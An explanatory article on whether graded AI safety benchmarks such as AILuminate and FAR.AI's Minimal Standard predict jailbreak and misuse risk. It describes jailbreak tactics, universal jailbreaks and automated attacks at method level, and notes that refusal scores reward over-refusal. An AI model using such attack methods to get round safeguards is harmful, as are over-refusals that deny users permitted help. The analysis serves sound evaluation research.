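# Do graded AI safety benchmarks predict misuse and jailbreak risk?

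## How a safety grade is made and what it could predict

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of hazardous requests and a written standard for judging the answers. Testers send the requests to an AI system, count the answers that break the standard and publish the result as a score. Some benchmarks also turn the score into a grade for readers without technical training. The best known of these is AILuminate, which rates chatbots on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. The nonprofit MLCommons developed it in partnership with the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore.

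Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is user input meant to get the system to do what these safeguards should prevent. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from a forthcoming update to the international standard for AI terminology. It treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, a wider class of attack in which the manipulating text can also come from outside sources, such as a document the system retrieves. A user can attempt a jailbreak through the ordinary prompt box, without access to the model's inner workings. According to the draft standard, jailbreaks "cannot be prevented entirely". Buyers can therefore only compare products by how often and how easily jailbreaks succeed.

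That comparison was hard to make before AILuminate. Developers reported results on a narrow and idiosyncratic choice of tests, so the figures for rival products were seldom comparable. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. When MLCommons launched AILuminate v1.0 in December 2024, Camille François of Columbia University welcomed it as a shared foundation for an "often-fractured AI safety ecosystem" (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024).

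Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) wanted the overall grade in *AILUMINATE* to help a nontechnical person decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. A hospital or bank that deploys a language model may also have to show a regulator or auditor why it believes the model is safe enough. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that an ad hoc collection of attacks serves this purpose badly, because the auditor cannot tell why the testers chose some attacks and left out others.

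Such scores remain in demand. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the organization has now benchmarked 109 models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a rival index that a testing firm launched on December 1, 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with the firm's own adversarial test, and it credits a model for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

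Letter grades for companies' safety practices measure something different from benchmark grades. One example is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for which seven experts graded nine companies in the summer of 2026, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). The scale that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed in November 2026 is also different. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that it rates the severity of individual jailbreaks, not products.

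### From prompt to grade in AILuminate v1.0

Grading starts with a document that defines twelve categories of hazard. Five involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive). Five involve other kinds of harm: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two are sexual content and specialized advice, which an organization can leave out where they pose no hazard in its setting.

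Most of the crime categories allow information but not assistance. For example, a response may describe a violent crime, but it is graded as violating if it enables, encourages or endorses one. Information that anyone could find with a search engine generally passes, unless the user has shown malicious intent. Specialized advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral topics, passes if it includes a disclaimer and fails otherwise. Annotators ignore whether the advice is correct.

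MLCommons counts 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each set. Ghosh and colleagues released only a tenth of the practice set openly and supply the rest on request. The private set produces the official grade, and MLCommons keeps it confidential so that developers cannot train their systems on it.

Contractors wrote the prompts in the voice of two imagined users. The first asks directly for hazardous material, and the second, who knows a little about AI safeguards, tries a misleading pretext. Neither is an expert who studies the system's replies and adjusts the attack. Ghosh and colleagues state that such an expert would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers.

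The system under test then answers each prompt once, with no follow-up questions and nothing carried over from one prompt to the next. MLCommons tests the product as a user would encounter it, so a model accessed through a company's API may benefit from filters that the bare model lacks.

Each system gives thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so a group of AI models acts as the judge and labels each answer violating or nonviolating. Human raters check a small sample. The designers tuned the group to miss few violations, which leads to more false alarms. They keep secret which models are in the group and how their votes are combined. A developer who had the same judge could use it to filter a product's answers and get a perfect score even if the system wasn't perfectly safe.

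The arithmetic is short. The system's score S is its violation rate:

S = 100 × (violating answers ÷ all answers)

For four of the five grades MLCommons divides this by the violation rate of a reference system, which gives a ratio, S*. To find the reference, it takes the two best-scoring models that have openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores. The grades follow from fixed bands:

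| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1 percent or fewer, regardless of the reference system |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 times up to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

Excellent is the only grade with an absolute standard. It allows up to 12 violating answers on the 12,000 official prompts, and the designers set it beyond what systems could then achieve to give developers a goal. Every other grade is relative to the results of small, freely available models. The way the grades are defined guarantees that at least two of those models earn Good or better.

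Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference system to improve over the years, which would raise the standard for other systems. A product whose behavior has not changed could then slip from Good to Fair. Two Good grades from different years may reflect quite different violation rates, and a buyer could not tell from the grade alone. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, similarly cautions that a good grade indicates risk as low as or lower than that of today's accessible models, within the tested scope, and does not mean that a system is "risk free".

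### Adding the attacks

AILuminate v1.0 mostly measures how a system responds to harmful requests from people who make little effort to trick it. In October 2025, MLCommons published a companion test of how systems respond to known jailbreaks. It labeled the test version 0.5 and "Draft Release".

Goel and colleagues began with 1,200 seed prompts from the open part of the practice set, covering all twelve hazards. They sent each one unaltered to the system under test and recorded the share of safe answers. A program then rewrote each seed prompt with every attack tactic in the collection (at least 19) and sent the results to the same system. A single judge model labeled both sets of answers. MLCommons used it here instead of the v1.0 jury, partly because some attack prompts were too long for the jury's members. MLCommons considers the new judge's error rates too high for a finished benchmark.

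The headline measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe rate on plain prompts − safe rate under attack

In MLCommons's example, a system that answers safely 80 percent of the time on plain prompts and 60 percent of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. The seed prompts, judge and grade bands are the same in both cases, so the gap isolates the effect of the attacks fairly well.

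The team tested a convenience sample of 39 open-weight text models. MLCommons withheld their names, as it does for every benchmark still in development. The testers started from the 100 highest-placed open models on a public leaderboard in late August 2025, ran those that were easy to run and skipped any that failed. The sample included no closed commercial systems, which may have more layers of defense.

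Across the 39 models, the mean safe rate fell from 79.89 percent on plain prompts to 60.07 percent under attack, a Resilience Gap of 19.8 points. The share of violating answers roughly doubled, from one in five to two in five. Every model did worse under attack, and 35 lost at least one grade, with 29 dropping one and six dropping two. No model earned Excellent on plain prompts, and none earned a grade above Good under attack.

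The share of safe answers fell in nearly every hazard category. Hate had the largest drop, from 88.9 to 63.2 percent, while indiscriminate weapons dropped from 79.9 to 56.4 percent. Sexual content dropped by only 6.4 points, but its safe rate on plain prompts was already the lowest of any category, at 59.3 percent. A smaller trial of five models that accept images as well as text used different prompts and only two tactics, and found a mean drop of 25.3 points.

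The tactics differed far more than the hazards did. Two had a large effect on the overall score and the weakest had almost none, but every tactic except the weakest cut at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points. The grade weights all tactics equally, so adding weak ones makes every system look better. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the results "will depend critically on the choice of tactics", and they argue for choosing tactics that represent how people attack systems in practice.

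MLCommons planned to release a full version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a better judge and a public leaderboard that names the systems, but it had not appeared by early December 2026. A version 0.7 came out in February, which MLCommons (2026) introduced with the words "This is not a Benchmark release". In it, Maple and colleagues propose a way to sort single-prompt attacks into categories that don't overlap and to draw a balanced selection from them. In principle, this answers the complaint that tactics were chosen arbitrarily, but version 0.7 includes no new grades. The public results are still for unnamed open models from the summer of 2025.

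### A worked example

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* page, which gives the official results for the draft, lists the grade boundaries as 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% violating answers. The last three are set at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the rate of the reference, a small open model. Dividing each boundary by its multiplier shows that the model gave answers judged to be violating to about 15.4% of hazardous prompts.

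A system that performs at the average of the 39 gives safe answers to 79.89 percent of plain prompts. The other 20.1 percent of its answers are violating, which is 1.3 times the reference rate, so the grade is Good. Under attack, 39.9 percent of its answers are violating, which is 2.6 times the reference rate, so the grade is Fair.

A product can be graded Good even when more than a fifth of its answers to hazardous prompts are judged to break the standard, although some of those judgments will be false alarms. The same boundaries apply to both grades. If MLCommons had calculated a new reference rate from the reference model's answers under attack, a product that weakened in step with that model would have kept its Good grade.

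The bands are also wide enough that a system can have a large Resilience Gap and keep its grade, or a small one and drop a grade. Suppose the attacks raise one system's rate of violating answers from 8 percent to 23 percent. Its failures nearly triple, a gap of 15 points, but it is still graded Good. A second system that goes from 22 percent to 24 percent drops to Fair, because the cutoff is 23.1 percent. The two rates are therefore a better guide than the two grades to how well a product withstands these attacks.

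### Order, level and harm

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a later outcome. People have at least three outcomes in mind for safety grades, and a grade might predict one well and the others hardly at all.

The most modest thing a grade could predict is the order of products, meaning whether a chatbot graded Very Good will hold up better than one graded Fair when both are attacked with stronger methods. A buyer choosing between two products needs little more than this. The order could be right even if all the grades were far too high. To check, a researcher would grade a set of products, attack them all with the same stronger method and see whether the two rankings agree.

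A good grade on plain prompts may not predict resistance to jailbreaks. Goel and colleagues treat the two as independent, because a system can be strong in one without being strong in the other. In their results, three models earned Very Good on plain prompts, but under attack two of them dropped to Good and the third to Fair. Five others fell from Good to Poor, and a buyer who had seen only the plain grades would have had no warning of this. The results cover only 39 models, with names withheld, so they do not settle whether models usually keep their ranking under attack.

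A security team usually needs an accurate estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed. The jailbreak grade is a different kind of number because it averages results over all tactics and all prompts, but an attacker can try one tactic after another on the single request he cares about and stop at the first that works.

Even a system with a high safety grade can be likely to fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If a system meets the standard for Excellent with a violation rate of 0.1 percent, and each attack independently has that same chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests will fail however often the attacker repeats them, and a clever attacker learns from each refusal. In an early experiment described by Ghosh and colleagues, PRISM Eval, a company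 that builds automated attack tools, raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8 percent to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. Techniques that worked on one system were often weaker against another, which is a problem for any fixed test that treats all systems alike.

Harm in the world includes fraud, violence and weapons that people actually build. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish harm from a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, and from risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. AILuminate counts hazardous answers. Its designers did not develop its list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm, and the scoring reflects that. Each hazard supplies a twelfth of the prompts and every violation counts once, so an answer that helps with a nerve agent adds as much to the overall rate as one that gives stock tips without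 a disclaimer. The separate grades for each hazard help buyers tell these failures apart, if they read them.

A violating answer leads to injury only if someone wants to cause harm, the answer gives them something they could not easily have found elsewhere, and they carry out their plan. No list of prompts can measure these conditions. A product with a poor grade and few malicious users may do less damage than a well-graded one with hundreds of millions of users. To test whether grades predict harm, researchers would need records of misuse for each product and an estimate of how many people had tried to misuse it.

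## The case for grades as a minimum standard

People who defend safety grades argue that a common test, even a limited one, is better than the usual practice of letting each developer choose its own tests and describe the results itself. They add that a product which fails an easy test has a weakness its developer could have fixed. MLCommons makes this case for AILuminate, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, makes it for a minimum standard it published in July 2026. Defenders of grades rarely claim that a grade forecasts harm.

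### What a common test replaces

Developers usually report how a new model's safeguards compare with its predecessor's. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that these comparisons can show that a model has improved, but not whether it meets any common standard or how it compares with a competitor's.

Kaiyom and colleagues found that reporting was patchy in 2024. They looked for published results from 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks. Of the 120 combinations, only 17 had a full result for the current version of the model. Sixteen of the models, including GPT-4o, had no such result on any of the five. Outside testing did not always help, since the UK's AI Safety Institute reported results for five models without naming them. Kaiyom and colleagues then ran all 24 models on all five benchmarks so that readers could compare them.

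A purchasing officer who doesn't know how to evaluate an output filter can still compare two grades. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page lists teams that evaluate models for procurement among AILuminate's intended users. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a Global Assurance Program intended to produce a risk label for decision-makers and non-specialists, and it invited organizations to start using its benchmarks to assess vendors. The program's backers include KPMG, Qualcomm, Google and Microsoft. Google and Microsoft sell AI models, so they have a stake in how the label turns out.

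Some evidence suggests that people find such scores easy to read. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 users of a dashboard that grades AI models. Of these, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

Defenders of grades argue that they give companies an economic incentive to improve security. Goel and colleagues point out that a company that fixes jailbreaks quickly has no good way to prove this to buyers. They argue that without independent measurement, the makers of the most secure systems have little reason to keep improving their defenses. MLCommons cites the New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for safety. Over several decades, five-star cars went from a negligible share of one large market to more than 86 percent.

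That precedent suggests that manufacturers respond to public ratings, although the figure covers ratings, not injuries. Crash tests also have an advantage over AI benchmarks, because a concrete barrier stays the same as cars improve, while attackers look for new methods once the old ones stop working. An AI benchmark therefore has to keep changing to reward real improvement.

### Records for auditors

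ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. It requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, as the think tank CEPA explains. Private certification bodies audit the companies, and AWS, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations.

The standard prescribes procedures but does not specify which measurements would show that a model's risk is acceptable. MLCommons wants its benchmarks to supply those measurements. It is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42003, the guidance on implementing the standard, and says its focus there is showing how benchmarking fits into that implementation.

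Goel and colleagues go through ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause and suggest a use for the benchmark at each step:

| Part of the standard | What the organization does |
|---|---|
| Policy and objectives (clauses 5–6) | Sets safety targets using the grades, and the largest Resilience Gap it will accept for each hazard before release |
| Risk assessment (6.1) | Uses the safe rates and gaps for each hazard as evidence |
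| Risk treatment (6.1.3) | Chooses defenses, such as filters or human review, and records its reasons |
| Operation (8) | Repeats the test when the model changes, its use shifts or a new class of attack appears |
| Performance evaluation (9.1–9.3) | Tracks the grades, audits the test runs and sets thresholds that trigger a reassessment or a return to an earlier version |
| Improvement (10) | Takes corrective action when a gap is too large, then tests again |

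Goel and colleagues ask for a record of each run that includes the benchmark version, the judge's settings, the hardware and software, and a log of every prompt and response with the time and model version. They also ask for hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. If someone edits the data later, the codes no longer match. With these records, an auditor can check which test the company ran and on which model.

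Suppose a bank sets a limit of 15 points on how far its chatbot's safe rate for nonviolent crimes may drop under attack. (The average drop across MLCommons' 39 models was 22 points.) The chatbot's safe rate drops by 20 points, so the bank adds a filter. The rate drops by 12 points in the next test, and the auditor can follow every step.

However, the bank chose the 15-point limit itself, since neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the benchmark sets one. A bank that chose 30 could have released the chatbot without the filter and kept equally orderly records. The audit trail is evidence that a company measured its product and followed its own rules. A buyer also has to see the limit and the results to know whether the product is hard to break.

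### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out FAR.AI's own pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, which covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Under this standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of a designated set of jailbreaks can "reliably elicit operational compliance" in these areas. Operational compliance means specific guidance that someone could act on. FAR.AI tests for universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one area.

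Most of the techniques come from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that repeatedly query the live model and adjust to its replies. These can be powerful, but running them across so many requests would cost too much.

Timm and colleagues concede that it is hard to define how much security is enough, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point. They consider it much easier to define a minimum, which is that a model should have the defenses other developers already use widely. Anthropic introduced classifiers that screen for dangerous content with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with layered defenses for ChatGPT Agent that July, so a developer that falls short of the minimum in 2026 can hardly object that the technology does not exist.

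Another reason for FAR.AI to care more about the minimum than the best score is that someone refused by one chatbot can try another. The security of the whole field therefore depends heavily on the least secure capable model an attacker can reach, so raising the minimum could do more good than improving the most secure model.

This argument works best if the minimum applies to every model attackers can get. FAR.AI tested only closed models, which run on servers where the provider can add filters and monitoring. Attackers could still download an open-weight model and interfere with how it runs, even if every hosted product met the standard.

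FAR.AI suggests that governments require the AI models they buy to meet the standard, which would give developers a financial reason to fix models that fail. Governments could also use the results to decide where to spend limited testing budgets, and as a reference point when they coordinate internationally.

### Why a fail is stronger evidence than a pass

Timm and colleagues write that failing the standard "guarantees a lack of state-of-the-art security", but that meeting it does not guarantee that a model is secure. This is because a failure gives the testers a working attack, which the developer can rerun to check, while a pass means only that the testers found no such attack among the ones they tried.

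Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much this can matter. The numbers in this example are imaginary. Out of 1,000 AI products, 300 are strong, meaning they would hold out against a skilled team for a month, and 700 are weak. A buyer who knows nothing else should give any one product a 30 percent chance of being strong.

Now all 1,000 take a test made up of well-known attacks. Of the strong products, 98 percent pass. So do 70 percent of the weak ones, because the test leaves out the attacks that would break them. The buyer's new estimates are:

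P(strong | pass) = (0.98 × 0.30) ÷ (0.98 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.375

P(strong | fail) = (0.02 × 0.30) ÷ (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.028

Rounded to whole products, 784 of the 1,000 pass, and 294 of those are strong. Only 6 of the 216 that fail are strong. A pass raises the buyer's estimate that a product is strong from 30 percent to 37.5 percent, while a fail cuts it to less than 3 percent.

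The imbalance follows from how many products pass. When most products pass a test, a pass cannot be very reassuring, because the rise in the estimate after a pass, multiplied by the share of products that pass, always equals the drop after a fail multiplied by the share that fail. Here both come to about 5.9 percentage points.

FAR.AI's word "guarantees" goes further than the example, in which six strong products fail, but it is defensible because the claim is narrower. The standard requires only protection that other developers already provide, so a model that fails it lacks state-of-the-art safeguards almost by definition. The 75 percent threshold also makes it unlikely that a few mislabeled answers would cause a model to fail.

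MLCommons is cautious about its own grades too. Goel and colleagues state that the version 0.5 grading is not meant to assess risk. They write that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so any nonzero number of violating answers could represent nearly the same risk. They want the grades to show the Resilience Gap so that developers work to close it.

This disclaimer is in tension with the plan for ISO/IEC 42001. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes the Resilience Gap as a "direct quantitative input" to risk assessment. The two are compatible only if the organization adds what the benchmark leaves out, such as who might attack the product, how hard they would try and how much damage they could do. A company that uses the grade as its whole risk assessment is using it in a way that Goel and colleagues rule out.

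### Why MLCommons tests one prompt at a time

In the version 0.7 methodology of February 2026, Maple and colleagues limit the benchmark to attacks that an ordinary user could make in a single message. They exclude attacks that work gradually over a conversation, although they call these an important real-world threat. They also exclude attacks in other languages, instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, and tampering with a model's training.

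One reason to use fixed messages is that every product faces the same test. In a conversation, the attacker's next message depends on the system's last reply, so two products soon face different tests. If one does worse, the cause may be the product or the attacker's choices. Maple and colleagues also want to separate weaknesses in how a model handles prompts from weaknesses elsewhere. If a benchmark mixed jailbreaks with poisoned training data and attacks through tools, a developer could not tell which part of the system had failed.

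Another argument for grades is reproducibility. MLCommons objects that organizations with informal collections of attacks end up testing different things. Scores are also hard to compare over time, since a product's score may improve only because the new set of attacks is easier. Maple and colleagues therefore keep the meaning of their main categories fixed. When a new kind of attack appears, they can add a category for it without reclassifying the old attacks.

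MLCommons's rules require every attack to belong to exactly one category, based on how the prompt works, not on the harm it is meant to cause. Two people who apply the rules separately should choose the same category. MLCommons can then report a failure rate for each kind of attack, which helps a developer see which defense to repair. If an attack belonged to two categories, it would count twice and make the benchmark's coverage look better than it is.

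Under this rule, Maple and colleagues leave out, for now, prompts that combine several techniques when none clearly dominates. Timm and colleagues report that combining techniques often makes jailbreaks more effective, and they built their standard around such combinations. MLCommons' categories may therefore miss some of the attacks that buyers should worry about most.

A defender can answer that these omissions make a pass less informative but do not invalidate a fail. In the imaginary example, 70 percent of weak products passed because the test was narrow. Adding conversations to the test would catch more of them. But a product that gives dangerous help when sent one scripted message has a weakness, however many other attacks the testers left out. The methodology has not yet produced any passes or fails, partly because MLCommons has not analyzed how reliable its judge is for each kind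 of attack.

### How high to set the floor

A minimum standard that every product meets doesn't help buyers choose between products. The table shows the results of three imaginary tests on the same 1,000 products. The middle row is the test from the earlier example.

| Test | Strong products that pass | Weak products that pass | Total fails | Chance of being strong after a pass | Chance of being strong after a fail |
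|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 98% | 14 | 30.4% | 0% |
| Moderate | 98% | 70% | 216 | 37.5% | 2.8% |
| Hard | 90% | 20% | 590 | 65.9% | 5.1% |

Failing the easy test is conclusive evidence that a product is weak, but the test catches only 14 of the 700 weak products, so passing it is almost no evidence that a product is strong. Passing the hard test is useful evidence of strength, but that test also rejects 30 strong products, and their developers would reasonably resent this.

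Existing tests are hard enough that some products would fail them. Two of the four flagship models that FAR.AI compared had universal jailbreaks. MLCommons has no official pass mark, but a buyer could require a grade of Good or better under attack. At least 33 of the 39 models in the draft jailbreak benchmark would have fallen short, because 35 lost a grade and only two of those still had a Good.

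Those failures had no commercial consequences because MLCommons withheld the models' names, so buyers could not avoid the weak models and developers of the strong ones could not advertise their results. FAR.AI named the models, after giving the companies a fuller version of its report. But its procurement rule is still a proposal, so the main penalty for failing is bad publicity.

A government that adopted such a rule would have to decide which version of the test to use. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defenses develop, and AILuminate's boundaries change when its reference system does. A contract that names a fixed version will gradually become too lenient. If it requires the latest version instead, a supplier could fall out of compliance without changing its product.

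A simple pass mark also gives developers little reason to do more than pass. FAR.AI therefore supplements its standard with a ranking based on the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. AILuminate has two grades above Good, which likewise let companies show that they have invested beyond the minimum.

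## The case that a passing grade gives false assurance

Critics of safety grades can accept that a product which fails an easy test has a real weakness, but they dispute what a pass shows. They argue that a grade averages over many attacks, although an attacker needs only the best one. They also argue that the underlying score may not measure safety, and that people who see a good grade conclude more from it than the test supports. This last claim is important to their case because a flawed score misleads only people who trust it.

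### Averages hide the best attack

In MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark, every tactic counts equally toward the grade. Suppose testers try 20 tactics on a chatbot. One tactic gets a violating answer 60 percent of the time, and each of the other 19 does so 1 percent of the time. The overall rate of violating answers is:

(60 + 19 × 1) ÷ 20 = 3.95 percent

The cutoff for Very Good, the second-highest grade, is 7.7 percent on MLCommons' results page, so the chatbot earns that grade. But an attacker who knows the strong tactic succeeds on three out of five requests.

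The grade bands allow for worse results than this. If the strong tactic worked every time, the overall rate would be 5.95 percent and the grade would still be Very Good. If four tactics worked every time, the rate would be 20.8 percent and the grade would be Good.

The grade also depends on how many weak tactics the testers include. With four weak tactics instead of 19, the rate rises to 12.8 percent and the grade falls to Good, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Goel and colleagues saw weak tactics dampen strong ones in their own results, and they take this as a reason to test a broad range of tactics. A broader range makes testers more likely to find the attack that works, but if all tactics have equal weight, it also dilutes that attack's effect on the grade.

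A buyer can't easily guess which tactic is dangerous for a particular product. In MLCommons' small trial of models that accept images, one tactic produced violating answers every time against one model and never against another. An adversarial prompt can also backfire by confusing a system into giving a safer answer. Those answers improve the average score, but an attacker can ignore them.

Researchers have measured the gap between average and worst-case robustness in the older field of image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. Attackers can fool these programs with small changes to the pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten classifiers under one standard kind of change and then under several. Measured robustness fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when results were averaged over the different kinds, and by 23.5 points when only the worst kind for each model was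 counted. Chatbots may behave differently, but the example shows that an average score can overstate worst-case robustness even when it covers several kinds of attack.

### Reporting more than one number

Publishing only the best attack's success rate would also be incomplete. Chatbot A in the table is the one from the example. Chatbot B has no single serious weakness, because each of the 20 tactics succeeds on 3.95 percent of requests.

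| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 20 tactics | 3.95% | 3.95% |
| Best single tactic | 60% | 3.95% |
| Requests that at least one tactic breaks, if the tactics overlap completely | 60% | 3.95% |
| Requests that at least one tactic breaks, if they never overlap | 79% | 79% |

B looks far safer than A against an attacker who uses one favorite tactic. But B could be just as weak as A against an attacker who tries all 20, and you couldn't tell from the average result across tactics or the result for the best one.

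*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this argument about jailbreak research in general. It accepts that the best-attack rate correctly summarizes the strongest single version of an attack, but says researchers should also publish how much results vary between versions and the number of prompts on which at least one version succeeds.

MLCommons could calculate these figures without running another test. Its grading process already records whether each tactic succeeded for every system and seed prompt, but the overall grade uses only the average of those results.

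Defenders of the average can fairly reply that Goel and colleagues describe AILuminate's results as "indicators, not guarantees" and may add a separate risk assessment to a later version. The Very Good grade in the example is also hypothetical. No system in the draft scored above Good under attack, so a high jailbreak grade has not yet falsely reassured anyone.

A better defence of averaging over fixed tactics is that it gives every product the same test, whereas a best-attack rate depends on how hard the testers looked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many claims about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable, because the tests behind them differ or measure the wrong thing. MLCommons avoids the first problem by using a fixed test.

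This is a good reason to use the average to compare products under known attacks, but not to estimate how often an attacker would succeed. The average also doesn't cover attackers who adapt over several messages, and Cisco (2026) lists AILuminate among the single-turn benchmarks that understate this risk.

### From scores to harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. The review records which risks each benchmark covers, how it turns risk into a number and how it connects that number to the real world.

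Thermometers agree because their makers anchor the scale to physical points, such as the freezing point of water. Most safety scores have no such anchor. If a model's toxicity score falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm may not have fallen by the same proportion. Developers have usually not checked how the scale relates to harm.

| What Yu and colleagues found | Benchmarks out of 210 |
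|---|---|
| Test only known risks defined in advance | 170 |
| Rely mainly on pass/fail rates | 166 |
| Use isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 |
| Ground their definitions in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 |

Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the counts as indicative.

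AILuminate shares several of these weaknesses, including its fixed prompts and pass/fail labels, though it does have a detailed written standard for every hazard.

Yu and colleagues also show how similar scores can conceal very different exposure. They take the rate at which a model refuses each kind of hazardous request and combine it with how often people make such requests:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

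Their example uses benchmark results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and query shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

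The last column applies the formula to the published inputs. Yu and colleagues report 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but those values do not follow from the inputs. Their conclusion still holds with the corrected values. All four refusal rates are above 80 percent, but exposure varies by a factor of about 800. The model refuses sexual requests more reliably than violent ones, but users would still get about six times as many unrefused answers about sex as about violence because they ask about sex much more often.

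Exposure still doesn't measure harm, because one answer that encourages self-harm may matter more than hundreds of explicit stories. AILuminate's overall rate doesn't account for frequency or severity.

Estimating actual losses from a benchmark score takes still more information. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6 percent by four factors that the benchmark doesn't supply: the share of queries that look like jailbreaks (about 1 percent), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (about 0.2 percent), 3.6 million queries a year, and average damages of about $31,600. Their estimate, which they call illustrative, is on the order of $10,000 a year.

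A benchmark designer can reasonably reply that assessing the other four factors is the deployer's responsibility, since MLCommons can't know how many people will use a bank's chatbot or what they will ask it. But a deployer who doesn't assess them knows only how often the model failed on the benchmark's prompts, which someone else wrote.

### Benchmarks that rank models differently

A scale with no fixed reference point can still rank products correctly. If it does, two benchmarks that measure the same quality should rank the same models similarly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Of those benchmarks, 39 were on safety, but AILuminate was not included.

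They first labeled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. Then they ran the models on the benchmarks and used Spearman correlation to measure how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best models scored too close to the middle of the field and four because formatting problems distorted the rankings.

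Benchmarks of the same capability agreed fairly consistently, but correlations between safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content varied widely and were often near zero or negative. A model near the top of one refusal benchmark could therefore be mediocre on another.

Desai and colleagues also looked at individual test items. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether they could predict an AI model's results better with a separate underlying trait for each benchmark than with one trait for both. They scored the predictions using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A large improvement suggests that the two benchmarks measure different things.

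| Pairs of benchmarks | Average improvement in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Both on refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety concept, all types | 0.032 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

By this measure, refusal benchmarks are less consistent with one another than capability benchmarks are, but more consistent than safety benchmarks in general. An improvement of 0.021 is also small, so the item-level evidence against refusal benchmarks is weaker than the scattered rankings suggest.

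Some of the disagreement between benchmarks arises because a model's score partly reflects how well it handles the test's format. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. For example, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which an AI judge reads free-form answers.

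Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (over-refusal), so refusal benchmarks partly reward general caution. AILuminate's grade has the same flaw, because a chatbot that refused every request would produce no violating answers and earn a grade of Excellent.

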